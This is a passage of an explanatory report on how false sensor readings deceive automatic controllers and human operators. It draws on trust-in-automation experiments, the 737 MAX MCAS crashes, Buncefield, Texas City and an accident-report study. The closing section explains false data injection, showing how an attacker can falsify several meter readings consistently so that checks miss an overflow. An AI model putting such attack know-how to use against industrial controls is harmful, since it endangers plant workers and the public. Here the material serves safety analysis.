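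In March 2026 the regulator moved to a fuller engineering analysis, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. The analysis focuses on whether the system can detect degradation and alert the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). The timing of the alert matters as much as the detection, because a car at 100 km/h covers 28 m every second, and a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 42 m before touching the brake.

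In July, NHTSA followed up with a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The regulator writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was up to them to avert the hazard. It asks how long the system takes to recognise that its view has become obscured, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. Tesla may find this last question hard to answer from its logs, because they contain no entry for a condition the software never recognised.

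The engineering analysis was still open in October 2026, and opening one does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect. Tesla has said that a newer technique, "direct photon counting", eliminates the effect of glare. When NHTSA closed the preliminary stage, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the technique or in which cars.

Glare dazzles drivers too, so a driver is not a fully independent check on a camera. But a dazzled driver knows it and can slow down, unless they have stopped watching the road. Digital Trends (2026) reports a crash in California on 13 October 2026 in which a Tesla hit a parked patrol car and the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Nobody had independently confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played any part. FSD uses a cabin camera to check that the driver is paying attention, but according to Tesla's manual,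 this monitoring does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes.

### Trust and memory in people

An operator can remember last winter's fault, walk over to the glass tube, or ask a colleague. This takes time and attention, which people do not divide evenly. In a well-known group of experiments, researchers studied what leads operators to leave a process to the automation or take it over by hand.

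In 1992 Lee and Moray put people in charge of a simulated pasteurisation plant that they could run automatically or by hand, and introduced faults. They used a regression model to identify what made trust in the automatic controllers rise or fall, and time-series analysis to describe how it changed. A function of the second kind makes present trust depend partly on earlier trust. Take an invented example in which an operator rates trust from 0 to 100 after every run, and

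new trust = 0.6 × old trust + 0.4 × performance in the latest run

When performance is steady at 90, the operator's trust is also 90. A single bad run at 40 lowers trust to 70. If performance then returns to 90, trust rises to 78, 83 and 86 over the next three runs, so a fault that lasts one run affects the operator for several.

Lee and Moray also proposed that the choice between automatic and manual control depends on operators' trust in the controllers and their confidence in working by hand. If the invented operator's self-confidence is 75, he or she would favour manual control after the bad run and automatic control again after the next good run. An operator with a self-confidence of 50 would stay with automatic control throughout. Two people can therefore see the same false reading and do opposite things, even if neither is mistaken about the plant. Lee's thesis, *Trust, self-confidence,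 and operators' adaptation to automation*, extended this work with four experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant.

In 1996 Muir and Moray reported two more experiments on operators' trust, in *Trust in automation. Part II*. Operators used the automation they trusted and worked by hand where they distrusted it. Trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that didn't harm the plant's overall performance. An obviously wrong display could therefore make operators lose trust in a sound controller, even if the display plays no part in control.

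Operators monitored the automation less the more they trusted it, and this is the finding that matters most for false readings. A long run of correct readings builds trust, so people are likely to check least on the equipment that has worked best. The tank with the stuck transmitter overflows after 1,000 seconds, so an operator who reads the glass tube every 5 minutes will read it at least three times before then. If the operator trusts the transmitter enough to read the tube only every 20 minutes, there is about one chance in six that the tank overflows before the next reading.

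How trust begins is less certain. Muir and Moray found that it grows first from faith, then from dependability and lastly from predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure with undergraduates on a simulated pasteuriser that made various errors, but faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. There is more support for the broader claim that trust affects how much people rely on automation. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argue this from both laboratory experiments and studies of real workplaces. Most of the laboratory work uses simulated plants in which nobody can get hurt, so it is better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size in a refinery.

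People also get stuck on a goal. In *Cognitive Conflict in Human-Automation Interactions* (2012), Dehais and colleagues had volunteers supervise a ground robot searching for a target. When its battery ran low, the robot turned back to base automatically. Many of the volunteers, intent on the target, kept trying to regain control instead of working out why the robot had turned. The readings were accurate and the automation was doing the right thing, but these volunteers did not take in the evidence in front of them that would have ended the conflict.

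### Automation bias and false alarms

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, in severe cases despite contradictory evidence. It distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction. At the example tank, an operator makes an error of omission by leaving the glass tube unread because the screen shows a steady 2 m, and an error of commission by opening the drain because the screen falsely shows 4 m.

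Two examples show that people can trust automation too much even when they are neither ignorant nor rushed. Tesla's then president, testing the company's earlier Autopilot system in 2016, admitted that he had missed his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. In the UK Post Office scandal, a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. The system's users trusted its incorrect output despite many years of contrary evidence, as if hundreds of thefts were more likely than a software fault.

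Accepting the automated reading can be reasonable, though. Suppose that on any given day the tank's transmitter has one chance in 1,000 of being wrong, and the glass tube, which clogs easily, has one chance in 100. If the two disagree, the odds are about ten to one that the tube is at fault. An operator who sides with the transmitter is therefore reasoning well, but will still be wrong in about one disagreement out of eleven. After an accident, such an error can look like blind faith in the machine. To call it automation bias, an investigator would need to show that the operator trusted the transmitter more than its record justified, or skipped an easy check.

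The opposite error is to ignore a correct warning. Suppose an alarm detects 95% of false readings and goes off on 5% of shifts with no fault, while a real fault occurs on one shift in 200. Over 20,000 shifts there are 100 faults, and the alarm catches 95 of them. It also goes off on 995 healthy shifts. It is right on 95% of shifts, yet more than nine out of ten alarms are false. An operator who learns from experience will learn to take the alarms lightly, including the 95 real ones.

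Below some level of reliability, people may also do better without any aid. Wickens and Dixon, in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), pooled 20 studies of people working with fallible diagnostic aids and put that level at about 70%. Their explanation is that busy people keep depending on a bad aid when they could ignore it, and people's results did depend more strongly on the aid's reliability when the workload was high. The 70% is an average over different tasks and should not serve as a design limit. The alarm in the example is far above 70% by the same measure, but most of its warnings are still false because real faults are rare, which the measure does not take into account.

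Wen lists typical values from layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the failure probabilities of successive safeguards. The probability of failure is 1 in 100 for a control loop, 1 in 100 for a trained person who is not under stress, and 1 in 10 for an operator's response to an alarm. These values are conventions for calculation and do not come from an experiment on false readings. Multiplying the values for the loop and the alarm response gives a 1 in 1,000 probability that both fail. But if the alarm depends on the same transmitter as the loop, a false reading can defeat both, and the combined probability for that fault stays close to 1 in 100.

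### AI advice in a control room

In the pasteurisation experiments, people chose between their own control and an automatic controller. Newer systems may instead leave the controls to the operator and offer advice. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), 92 volunteers in four groups of 23 ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. The first group had paper procedures and unprioritised alarms. The second had paper procedures and prioritised alarms, and the third had the procedures on screen. The fourth also had an AI tool that suggested what to do. The tool used a Bayesian network (a model of how likely each cause is, given the evidence) and reinforcement learning.

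Instruments or equipment failed in all three test scenarios. In the first, the device that measures and controls the pressure in the methanol tank failed, and the volunteers had to work the nitrogen valve by hand. In the second, the nitrogen valve failed. In the third, a temperature controller and the manual control for the cooling water both failed, so the volunteers had to watch the reactor temperature themselves while waiting for repairs.

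In the sessions observed for *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), many people in the fourth group preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI's suggestions. Some turned to the AI only when they had no time to follow a procedure properly, and several did not notice a suggestion at first. When people tried to follow both sources at once, the two sometimes seemed to conflict, and people then usually stopped using the AI, which they regarded as unhelpful.

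Amazu and colleagues attribute these conflicts to confusion, because the AI's advice largely repeated the procedures in another form. If so, the volunteers rejected advice that agreed with what they were already doing. In the terms used at the start, this was an interpretation conflict in which the readings did not differ and the diagnosis may not have differed either. It was also contrary to automation bias, since people kept to the familiar procedures and gave up the AI's advice.

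The volunteers were clearly overloaded. In the last scenario, a supervisor told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them focused on it alone while other alarms were active. The group without prioritised alarms took longer to react and respond, and some of them started with the wrong procedure. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue.

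These are mostly observations and do not measure how the AI tool affected performance. Most of the volunteers were master's students in chemical engineering with an hour's training. Experienced operators might notice more, or might trust a new tool even less. The trial still suggests that advice about a faulty instrument can fail for reasons unrelated to whether it is correct.

### The two compared

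Wen's general comparison of people and AI in process safety, based on brainstorming and published literature, describes people as slow and imprecise but able to observe many kinds of things and learn from failure. It describes AI as fast and precise, with fixed inputs and a fixed objective. Most of this is reasonable, but two entries need qualifying. Wen calls AI's observation highly precise, but a precise reading can still be wrong, as when a stuck transmitter shows 2.000 m while the tank overflows. Wen also calls AI rational and people emotional, but a controller that shuts the inlet of a half-full tank is only following its rule, and an operator who distrusts a transmitter after three failures is using evidence that the rule leaves out.

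None of the experiments described here gave a person and a controller the same false reading under the same conditions. Wen's separator experiment used a second controller in place of a person, and in the pasteurisation and formaldehyde plants the researchers studied only people. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest comparing human operators with the language models on their scenarios, giving both the same information and time. Their pressure fault would suit this test because it leaves three hours to notice that something is wrong. For now, the two middle columns below draw on different plants, faults and decades.

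| | Automated controller | Person | What the entries rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A fixed loop responds at its next sample. Language models averaged 8 to 405 seconds per decision. | Often minutes in a control room, and longer when alarms have no priority | The language-model times are measurements by Vyas and Mercangöz, and the effect of alarm priority is an observation by Amazu and colleagues. The rest is argument. |
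| Sources of evidence | Only its inputs, which may all be false or impaired | A second gauge, a view of the plant or a colleague, but less checking where trust is high | The link between trust and checking comes from experiments by Muir and Moray. The rest is argument from how the systems work. |
| Use of history | A fixed loop adds up past errors, false ones included. A learned controller depends on what its training data contained. | Remembers past faults, and trust stays low for a while after one | The human entry rests on experiments by Lee and Moray, and the entry for controllers on argument. |
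| Typical error | Acts fully on a false reading, or fails to detect that its sensor is impaired | Accepts the automation without checking, or ignores a correct warning after many false ones | Simulation and NHTSA's crash inquiry support the entry for controllers. Experiments and case studies support the human entry, and the false-alarm arithmetic is argument. |

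## What do accidents show about who was deceived?

Accidents put a person and a controller in front of the same false reading, which the experiments on operators and controllers did not do. Flight recorders and plant logs often let investigators work out what each instrument showed, what the controller commanded and what the people did about it. In some accidents only the controller acted on the false reading, in others only the people did, and in a few the plant had no working instrument to contradict it. (A controller has no beliefs, so to call it deceived is shorthand for saying that it acted on a false reading.)

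### One false sensor on two flights

The Boeing 737 MAX has a vane on each side of its nose that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is software that responds to a large angle by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS acts only when the autopilot is off and the flaps are up, and it originally used only one of the two vanes.

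KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's final report on Lion Air flight 610, describes two flights with the same false reading. On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left sensor because the captain's speed and altitude displays had repeatedly failed. The replacement was wrong by about 21°, most likely because a repair shop had misaligned it. The installation test could have revealed an error that large, but the engineer did not record the values, and KNKT could not establish what the test had shown.

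A crew then flew the aircraft to Jakarta. The captain's control column shook throughout the flight to warn of a stall that was not happening, and MCAS pushed the nose down 12 times. After about 3 minutes and 40 seconds of this, the pilots used the cutout switches to turn off the stabiliser's electric trim. They adjusted the stabiliser by hand from then on and landed safely.

The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft, with 189 people on board. At one point the left vane recorded 18° nose up while the right one recorded 3° nose down. The captain's speed and altitude readings were wrong too, because the aircraft uses the angle of attack to correct both. The first officer sought a third reading by asking the air traffic controller for the aircraft's altitude. The controller answered 900 feet, which was between the captain's 790 and the first officer's 1,040. This could not show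 which reading was right, because the controller's radar screen shows the altitude that the aircraft itself transmits.

MCAS first acted when the pilots retracted the flaps, and it ran for about 10 seconds. They extended the flaps again, which happened to disable MCAS, and retracted them less than three minutes later. They had no way of knowing that the flaps affected MCAS, because Boeing had left the system out of the flight manual with the agreement of the US Federal Aviation Administration.

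Over about the next five minutes, MCAS acted 21 times. The pilots responded with the trim switch, which moves the stabiliser back but also resets MCAS, so it can act again five seconds later. The times in KNKT's account add up to about 96 seconds of nose-down movement and about two minutes of nose-up movement. The aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet.

The captain then handed control to the first officer, who had been reading out the unreliable airspeed checklist, without telling him how much trimming the aircraft needed. The stabiliser was at 5.4 units, on a scale where lower numbers mean more nose-down trim.

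| Seconds after the first officer took control | Automatic nose-down trim | Lowest setting recorded | First officer's nose-up trim | His pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 s | 3.4 | 1 s | Not stated |
| 21 | 3 s | 2.9 | 5 s | 65 lb |
| 33 | 8 s | 1.3 | 2 s | 82 lb |
| 49 | 4 s | 0.3 | 2 s | 93 lb |

The recording ended 60 seconds after the pilot took control, and everyone on board died. His pull on the column had reached 103 lb (47 kg), above the 75 lb limit in US regulations. On earlier versions of the 737, pulling the column back interrupts electric nose-down trim. Boeing had designed that function to be disabled while MCAS was operating.

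Only the software, MCAS, acted on the false angle-of-attack reading. The pilots knew that their instruments disagreed and fought the nose-down movement from the start, but they never worked out why it kept coming back. The cutout switches are part of the checklist for a runaway stabiliser, which moves continuously, whereas MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts and stopped whenever the pilots trimmed. The noise of the shaking control column may also have hidden the sound of the trim wheel turning.

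In its hazard assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a mistaken activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic trim function, within three seconds and then fully restore the aircraft's trim. Its simulator tests moved the stabiliser by 0.6°, the original limit for one activation, but Boeing later raised the limit at low speed to 2.5°. The tests did not include a false angle-of-attack reading or repeated activations. At the higher limit, two uncorrected activations are enough to drive the stabiliser to its nose-down stop at 4.2°.

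The two crews had the same aircraft and the same fault, so their flights are the closest thing to a controlled comparison among these accidents. The first captain had discussed the aircraft's condition with the engineer in Denpasar. He handed control to his first officer, whose instruments were correct, and asked crew members travelling as passengers to help in the cockpit. The voice recorder of flight 610 contains no discussion of the aircraft's earlier faults. Any of these differences might have mattered, but two flights are too few to show which did.

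On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. Investigators agree that false values from the left angle-of-attack sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, but disagree about why the values were false. In its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), Ethiopia's accident bureau (EAIB) blames electrical faults that dated from the aircraft's production. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the sensor's vane had broken off after hitting something, most likely a bird.

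The Ethiopian pilots used the cutout switches, which Boeing had drawn attention to after the first crash. They were flying too fast to turn the trim wheel by hand, and MCAS acted once more, apparently after they had restored electric power to the trim. The French investigation bureau (BEA, 2023) accepts the findings on MCAS but wants more analysis of the crew's performance, especially between the loss of the vane and the first MCAS activation. That period matters to the question of who was deceived because the crew already had false warnings, but nothing was yet pushing the nose down. Boeing has since redesigned MCAS to act only if both sensors agree.

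### Other controllers that acted on false readings

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, showed −8 feet. The autothrottle, which sets engine power, used that reading and cut the engines to idle, as it would just before touchdown. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which was correct, and raised the nose to stay on the approach path. The aircraft slowed nearly to a stall. The crew noticed too late to recover, and nine people died.

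The two automatic systems were therefore using different height readings, and opposed each other before the pilots did anything. The pilots were not exactly deceived about the height, but because the aircraft had started its approach too high, they expected the engines to idle for a while. A false reading is harder to notice when the controller's response to it happens to suit the situation.

A Qantas Airbus A330 had a different kind of fault on 7 October 2008. It was cruising off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending bursts of false values, including very high angles of attack. To filter out such spikes, the flight computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds after a jump, then went back to using current data. A single short spike did no harm, but a second one that arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended got through the filter, and the computers pushed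 the nose down.

The captain pulled back on his stick at once, but at first the aircraft did not respond. The same thing happened a few minutes later. More than 100 people were hurt, many because they were not wearing seat belts. The crew diverted and landed. The pilots had no reason to believe the aircraft was near a stall, so the conflict was between a correct crew and a controller with a false reading.

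False readings can also make a safety rule dangerous. In 2008 the pilots of a Learjet 60 selected reverse thrust to stop on a runway in South Carolina after its underinflated tyres had exploded and damaged sensors in the wheel well. As Surfing Complexity recounts from the official report, the damaged sensors caused the control system to treat reverse thrust as unsafe and stow the reversers. The engines then produced forward thrust while the levers were still in the reverse position, and four people died. Stowing the reversers after a fault is sensible in flight, where reverse thrust could make the aircraft uncontrollable, but here it worked against the crew's attempt to stop.

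*Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation*, the French Ministry of Ecology's study of 325 accidents, describes a 1997 accident at an ammonia plant in which the control system acted on a false signal. An electrical malfunction sent a signal that a compressor had shut down, and the automation closed the valve that let liquid ammonia out of a scrubber, a vessel for removing leftover gases. The scrubber filled and ammonia escaped. The local control system raised no alarm, and a control-room operator discovered the leak by its smell. The plant later replaced the signal relay with a safety mechanism independent of the process controller.

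### A false reading in a predictive controller

Most of these controllers followed fairly simple rules. *Shadow operator* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes an accident with a more capable one, at a plant in Nanjing that cools air until it separates into oxygen, nitrogen and argon. The controller used model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates, from a model of the process, which moves will bring the outputs to their targets. When the accident happened, it was changing the plant's oxygen output to suit demand from a steelworks. An operator making such a change manually typically makes 80 to 100 adjustments, and has 20 minutes for a change of 5%.

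One of the controller's most heavily weighted measurements at the Nanjing plant read about 2.56% too low. An error of the same proportion in the example tank's level would be 5 cm, which would not be dangerous, but the plant has much tighter margins because its oxygen must be at least 99.6% pure. The controller made the wrong adjustments based on the false value and caused a nitrogen blockage, in which nitrogen collects in the argon columns and disrupts them.

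The operators did not understand what the controller was doing and let it continue until the blockage indicator fell below 97% and set off an alarm. They then switched off the controller and ran the plant manually, but they were slow and inefficient, and the indicator fell below 92%, the level at which the plant must stop production. The accident lasted six hours. The plant discharged a large amount of argon, and its impure oxygen seriously affected steelmaking downstream.

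Yang and colleagues name three contributing factors: the false reading, the operators' failure to recognise the abnormal moves, and the slow takeover. The order of events supports the first two. The third is plausible, but the account does not show how much a faster takeover could have limited the damage after the alarm sounded, and Yang and colleagues use the accident to argue for a training system they developed. They also report that an instrument engineer recalibrated the measurement during the accident, but their wording doesn't make clear whether this corrected the error or introduced it. If it introduced the error, a person supplied the false reading.

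The Lion Air pilots on flight 610 opposed the automation within seconds but could not overcome it. In Nanjing, nobody opposed it until the alarm, although the operators could have seen the trend on a separate indicator of the blockage. Yang and colleagues say the controller performed admirably most of the time, and that record may have contributed to the delay, as the trust experiments would suggest.

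### People who relied on the wrong sign

The ambiguous relief-valve light described earlier was at Three Mile Island, the nuclear power station in Pennsylvania where a reactor core partly melted in 1979. Engineers had added the light because the valve had stuck open during start-up tests. But it was connected to the electrical supply of the solenoid that operated the valve, so it went out when the power went off, whether or not the valve had closed. On the day of the accident, the valve stuck open again, but the light was out, so the operators thought the valve was closed. Surfing Complexity reports that they did not diagnose the problem correctly for several hours.

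As water escaped through the valve, the pressure fell and emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. The operators cut back the flow because a gauge on the pressuriser, a tank connected to the top of the cooling circuit, showed the water level rising, and they had been trained to avoid filling the circuit completely. The gauge was measuring the water in the pressuriser correctly, but with a leak at the top of that tank and steam forming elsewhere, the level no longer indicated how much water covered the core.

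The automatic system responded correctly to low pressure, and the operators overrode it because they misinterpreted two indications, a light and a gauge. In the terms used for the example tank, this was chiefly an interpretation conflict. A repair technician who tested both instruments that morning might have found them in working order.

A history of false alarms misled the operators of a refinery storage tank. The tank had two level sensors, a radar and a float on a wire. The radar gave a high-level alarm while the float showed a normal level. The radar had failed several times in the past year and the float had no known failures, so the operators believed the float, requested maintenance on the radar and left the tank for the next inspection round. The radar was correct, and the tank overflowed.

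They reasonably believed the float, since it had the better record, but it was unreasonable to keep filling without checking the level. Checking or stopping would have caused little disruption, so it was worth doing even if nine out of ten such alarms came from a faulty radar sensor. How quickly to check depends on both which instrument is probably right and how bad it would be if the other one were right.

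In *Beyond back-to-basics*, refinery engineer Norman Lieberman describes making a similar mistake while starting up a sulphur recovery unit in Texas City during a strike in 1980. A colleague told him that the ceramic inserts in the furnace were glowing yellow, which meant a temperature near 3,000°F (about 1,650°C), the most they could stand. He replied that the instrument showed 1,800°F and told her to turn up the gas. Workers had pushed the temperature probe only halfway through the furnace's brick lining, so it measured the brick instead of the fire. The inserts melted, and the unit was out of service for two weeks.

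A colleague beside Lieberman had evidence that contradicted the probe's reading, but Lieberman trusted the reading. No automatic controller was involved. A controller regulating the gas from the same probe, with a higher setpoint, would have done the same as Lieberman, and the colleague would have been the operator objecting to it.

### Accidents with nothing to disagree about

The accident most like the example of the tank with the stuck transmitter happened at Buncefield, an oil depot north of London, on 11 December 2005. Petrol was flowing into a storage tank from a pipeline when the tank's level gauge stuck. The control-room screen showed a steady level while the tank filled to the top. The gauge's own high-level alarms could not sound because they depended on the same reading. A separate high-level switch was meant to stop the flow, but it was not working. Petrol overflowed for more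 than 20 minutes before the vapour exploded. Nobody died, but more than 40 people were hurt.

The supervisors and the automatic protection had the same wrong information, or none, so neither intervened. The only clue on the screen was that the level line was too flat for a tank that was filling. A supervisor who remembered that petrol was still arriving could have noticed the contradiction by comparing the level with the flow, without a second gauge.

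At the BP refinery in Texas City on 23 March 2005, operators who were restarting a unit overfilled a tall distillation tower, far above the range of its level instrument. Liquid hydrocarbons passed through the tower's relief valves into a blowdown drum and out of its stack. The vapour cloud that formed then ignited and exploded, and 15 people died. Lieberman explains the false reading with an instrument that measures the pressure difference between two points, one above the other, and divides it by an assumed density. If the real density is ρ and the assumed one is ρ₀, then once liquid covers both points

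reading = 100% × ρ / ρ₀

Once the liquid rises above the upper measuring point, its height no longer affects the reading. If the liquid is 10% lighter than assumed, the display stays at 90% whether the surface is one foot or a hundred feet above that point. Lieberman advises distrusting a level reading that traces an absolutely straight line, and the Buncefield supervisors might have distrusted theirs for that reason.

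The official investigation, by the US Chemical Safety Board, gives a somewhat different account. It found that the instrument was a displacer, a weight that the surrounding liquid partly supports, and that the indicated level slowly fell while the tower overfilled. The reading fell because a fully submerged displacer responds to the liquid's density, and the liquid became less dense as it warmed. A falling reading is more deceptive than a constant one because it suggests that the tower is draining.

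The false level reading at Texas City reassured the operators on shift, but it is only partly true that it deceived the controller. Although the start-up procedure called for automatic level control at 50%, the operators kept the outlet valve on manual and closed for hours. The false reading stayed well above 50%, so a working level controller would have opened the outlet despite the error. A separate high-level alarm also failed to sound.

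### Sixty accident reports

Individual cases can show how a conflict develops, but not how common each kind of conflict is. Wen, Sajid and Arunthavanathan (2025) took a step toward counting them in *Risk Perception in Complex Systems*, which compares 30 accidents in process plants with 30 involving vehicles with partial to high automation. The plant reports came from the Chemical Safety Board and the vehicle reports from the NTSB, all published between 2017 and 2025.

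The study began with 70 reports, 10 of which were used to develop a data-extraction tool based on ChatGPT. For each of the other 60, the tool filled in a form covering the sensors, what triggered the accident, how the system detected and interpreted the risk, what the people did, and whether it helped. The first author checked the entries against the reports and prepared the data, and the other two then reviewed the results. No two people classified the cases independently, so there is no measure of how often two readers would have agreed.

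As one would expect, the triggers were mostly internal in the plants and mostly external on the roads. Plant triggers included worn equipment, drifting instruments and chemical reactions. On the roads, pedestrians and cyclists were the trigger in 10 cases and the behaviour of other vehicles in 7. In five vehicle cases the perception system misclassified or missed something in its surroundings. The table shows how Wen and colleagues classified the failures and the effect of human intervention.

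| | Process plants | Automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| **Type of failure** | | |
| Human error in a procedure or operation | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| Over-reliance on automation | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| Passive monitoring | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Mode confusion | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Late or missed maintenance or inspection | 23.3% | 3.3% |
| **Human intervention** | | |
| Effective | 2 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Partly effective | 3 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
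| Ineffective | 25 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Wen and colleagues add up the first four types and conclude that human-related failures account for 76.7% of the plant accidents and 96.7% of the vehicle accidents. But the five types add up to 100% in both columns, so the human share would be 100% if maintenance counted as human work. None of the types is a sensor fault, a software error or a bad design. An accident in which a camera missed a cyclist has to be counted under the driver's passive monitoring or another human failing. These categories guaranteed a high human share whatever the accident reports contained.

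The other comparisons are informative but rough. Passive monitoring was more than twice as common in the vehicle cases as in the plants, which fits the different jobs people had. In the vehicle cases, 53.3% of people had a supervisory role, compared with 23.3% in the plants, where 40% operated the process directly. The difference between two and four effective interventions is small enough to be due to chance.

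The paper describes its sample both as a stratified random sample and as the 30 most recent final reports on process plants, and these descriptions are hard to reconcile. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the number of vehicle reports is limited and that none of the plants used AI. They offer the plant cases as a guide to problems that AI might bring.

The main difficulty in determining who was deceived is that the form has no field for it. In the example printed in full, an operator added the wrong chemical to a tank and four people died in the explosion. The plant had no working gas detector, so there was no false reading for a controller to act on. To count deceived controllers and operators, someone would have to go back to the 60 reports and record what every instrument showed and who acted on it.

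### The disagreements that ended well

Accident reports cannot show how often people are right when they disagree with a controller, however carefully we read them. If an operator distrusts a false reading and prevents an accident by closing a valve by hand, no accident board writes a report. Wen and colleagues qualify their count of effective interventions by noting that it comes from accident reports. An intervention that fully succeeded would usually have kept the case out of their sample, so finding few of them is weak evidence about how well people intervene.

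Accident records can overstate how often operators are wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose operators and controllers disagree 1,000 times. The operator is right in 900 of these cases, and 2% of them still end in an accident, which makes 18 accidents. The operator is wrong in the other 100, and 20% of them end in an accident, which makes 20. Investigators would find that the operator was wrong in 53% of the 38 accidents, although operators were wrong in only 10% of the disagreements.

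In general, if r is the share of disagreements in which the operator is right, and a and b are the chances of an accident when the operator is right and wrong, then

share of accidents with the operator wrong = (1 − r)b / (ra + (1 − r)b)

A list of accidents shows only how often operators were wrong in the disagreements that ended in accidents. Suppose instead that operators are right in just half of all disagreements, and that accidents follow 18% of the disagreements in which they are right and 20% of those in which they are wrong. Operators would again be wrong in 53% of the accidents. The same accident record is therefore compatible with operators who are nearly always right and with operators who are right half the time. The same problem arises for controllers, since nobody investigates the cases in which an automatic system correctly overruled a mistaken person.

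The accidents described here include several examples of information that normally goes missing. The first Lion Air crew overcame the false sensor reading, but the captain's report did not mention the shaking column or the cutout switches. The manager on duty took the event for an everyday fault. The airline's safety department did not process the report until the next day because it arrived outside office hours. Under Indonesian law the flight was a serious incident that KNKT should have investigated, but KNKT examined it in detail only because the next flight crashed. KNKT also found that hazards made up only about 5% of the airline's safety reports in December 2018, and that the rest mostly described past events.

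The radio altimeter on the Turkish Airlines aircraft had caused the same problem on two recent approaches, and both times the crew corrected the engine power and landed. The gauge at Buncefield had stuck 14 times in just over three months before the explosion, and staff had sometimes freed it themselves. Few people outside the two companies would have heard of these events if the later accidents had not happened.

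In April 1975, Lieberman was walking round a unit at the Texas City refinery when he noticed a local gauge reading 450 psi on a tower designed for 360. A chemical had plugged both the relief valve and the connection to the pressure sensor. The controller and the high-pressure alarm shared that connection, so the control room had no warning and the controller was regulating the heat to the tower from a false pressure. Lieberman switched the heating to manual and moved the alarm to a different connection. An accident database would not include this incident, which is known only because he described it decades later.

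Databases have gaps for other reasons too. The French Ministry of Ecology warns that its database records events and does not measure reliability, and that reporting varies between industries. Inspectors watch some sites more closely than others, and some industries have better contacts with the people who run the database. Chemical plants accounted for 54% of the accidents in one of its tallies and refineries for 11%, but France had at most 13 refineries in the period and a great many chemical plants.

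The ministry also found that the yearly number of accidents involving the processing of sensor signals, by computers or by people in control rooms, tripled from 1992–2001 to 2002–2012, and suggests that the spread of automation might explain the increase. Without a count of the automated plants in operation, the figure cannot show whether each one became more dangerous. The ministry judged that 16% of the accidents in the study happened, or became worse, because automatic control was missing. The study could not include accidents that automatic control had prevented.

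Accident reports show that each pattern is possible and how it unfolds minute by minute. To estimate how often each party is right, researchers would need to start from the disagreements instead of the accidents. Much of the data already exists, because flight recorders and plant computers also record uneventful days. Researchers could search these records for every occasion on which two instruments differed by more than a set amount, then check which one was correct and what the operators did. This would supply the numbers missing from the formula, but it would miss cases in which the only contrary evidence was a smell, a glow in a furnace or a gauge not connected to the computer.

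## What changes when the false reading is deliberate?

A search of plant records for instruments that disagree would find many sensor faults, because a failing transmitter usually doesn't affect the meter next to it. The search could completely miss an attack, because someone who can alter readings can choose the false value, when it appears and whose screen shows it, and can change the neighbouring meters' readings to match.

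When a fault causes a false reading, the wiring determines whether the example tank's controller, the operator or both receive it. An attacker who can alter both the level reading sent to the controller and the number on the operator's screen can choose who receives a false value, and if both receive the same one, it causes no disagreement between them.

An attacker can also wait to falsify the reading until the pressure in the supply main rises. The stuck transmitter did no harm until the pressure rose, and in most weeks somebody would have noticed the flat line before then.

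### Readings that agree with one another

Suppose the example tank has a flow meter on each pipe. The supply pressure has risen, so the inflow is 0.07 cubic metres per second while the outflow is 0.05, and the level is rising by 2 mm a second. If the level transmitter sticks at 2 m, the flow meters reveal the fault. After five minutes, their readings show that the tank has gained 6 cubic metres of water, enough to raise the level by 60 cm, but the display still reads 2 m.

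If an attacker holds the reported level at 2 m and also reports the inflow as 0.05, the reported inflow equals the outflow and the level appears constant. The water balance closes, so the readings on the screen are consistent with each other, but the tank still overflows after 1,000 s. Only an independent check, such as two readings of the glass tube a minute apart, reveals the rise.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved a general version of this. Grid operators cannot measure everything they want to know, so a computer estimates it from many meters at once, using the model

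z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x is the list of n unknown quantities (the "state"), and e is the list of meter errors. H is a table of numbers with m rows and n columns that gives each meter's error-free reading for any state. In a grid, H depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties.

For the tank, x can be the true inflow and outflow. The three readings are those of the two flow meters and the rate at which the tank is storing water, calculated from the change in level. Flows are in cubic metres per second.

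| Reading | Row of H | Honest value | Error added | Value reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
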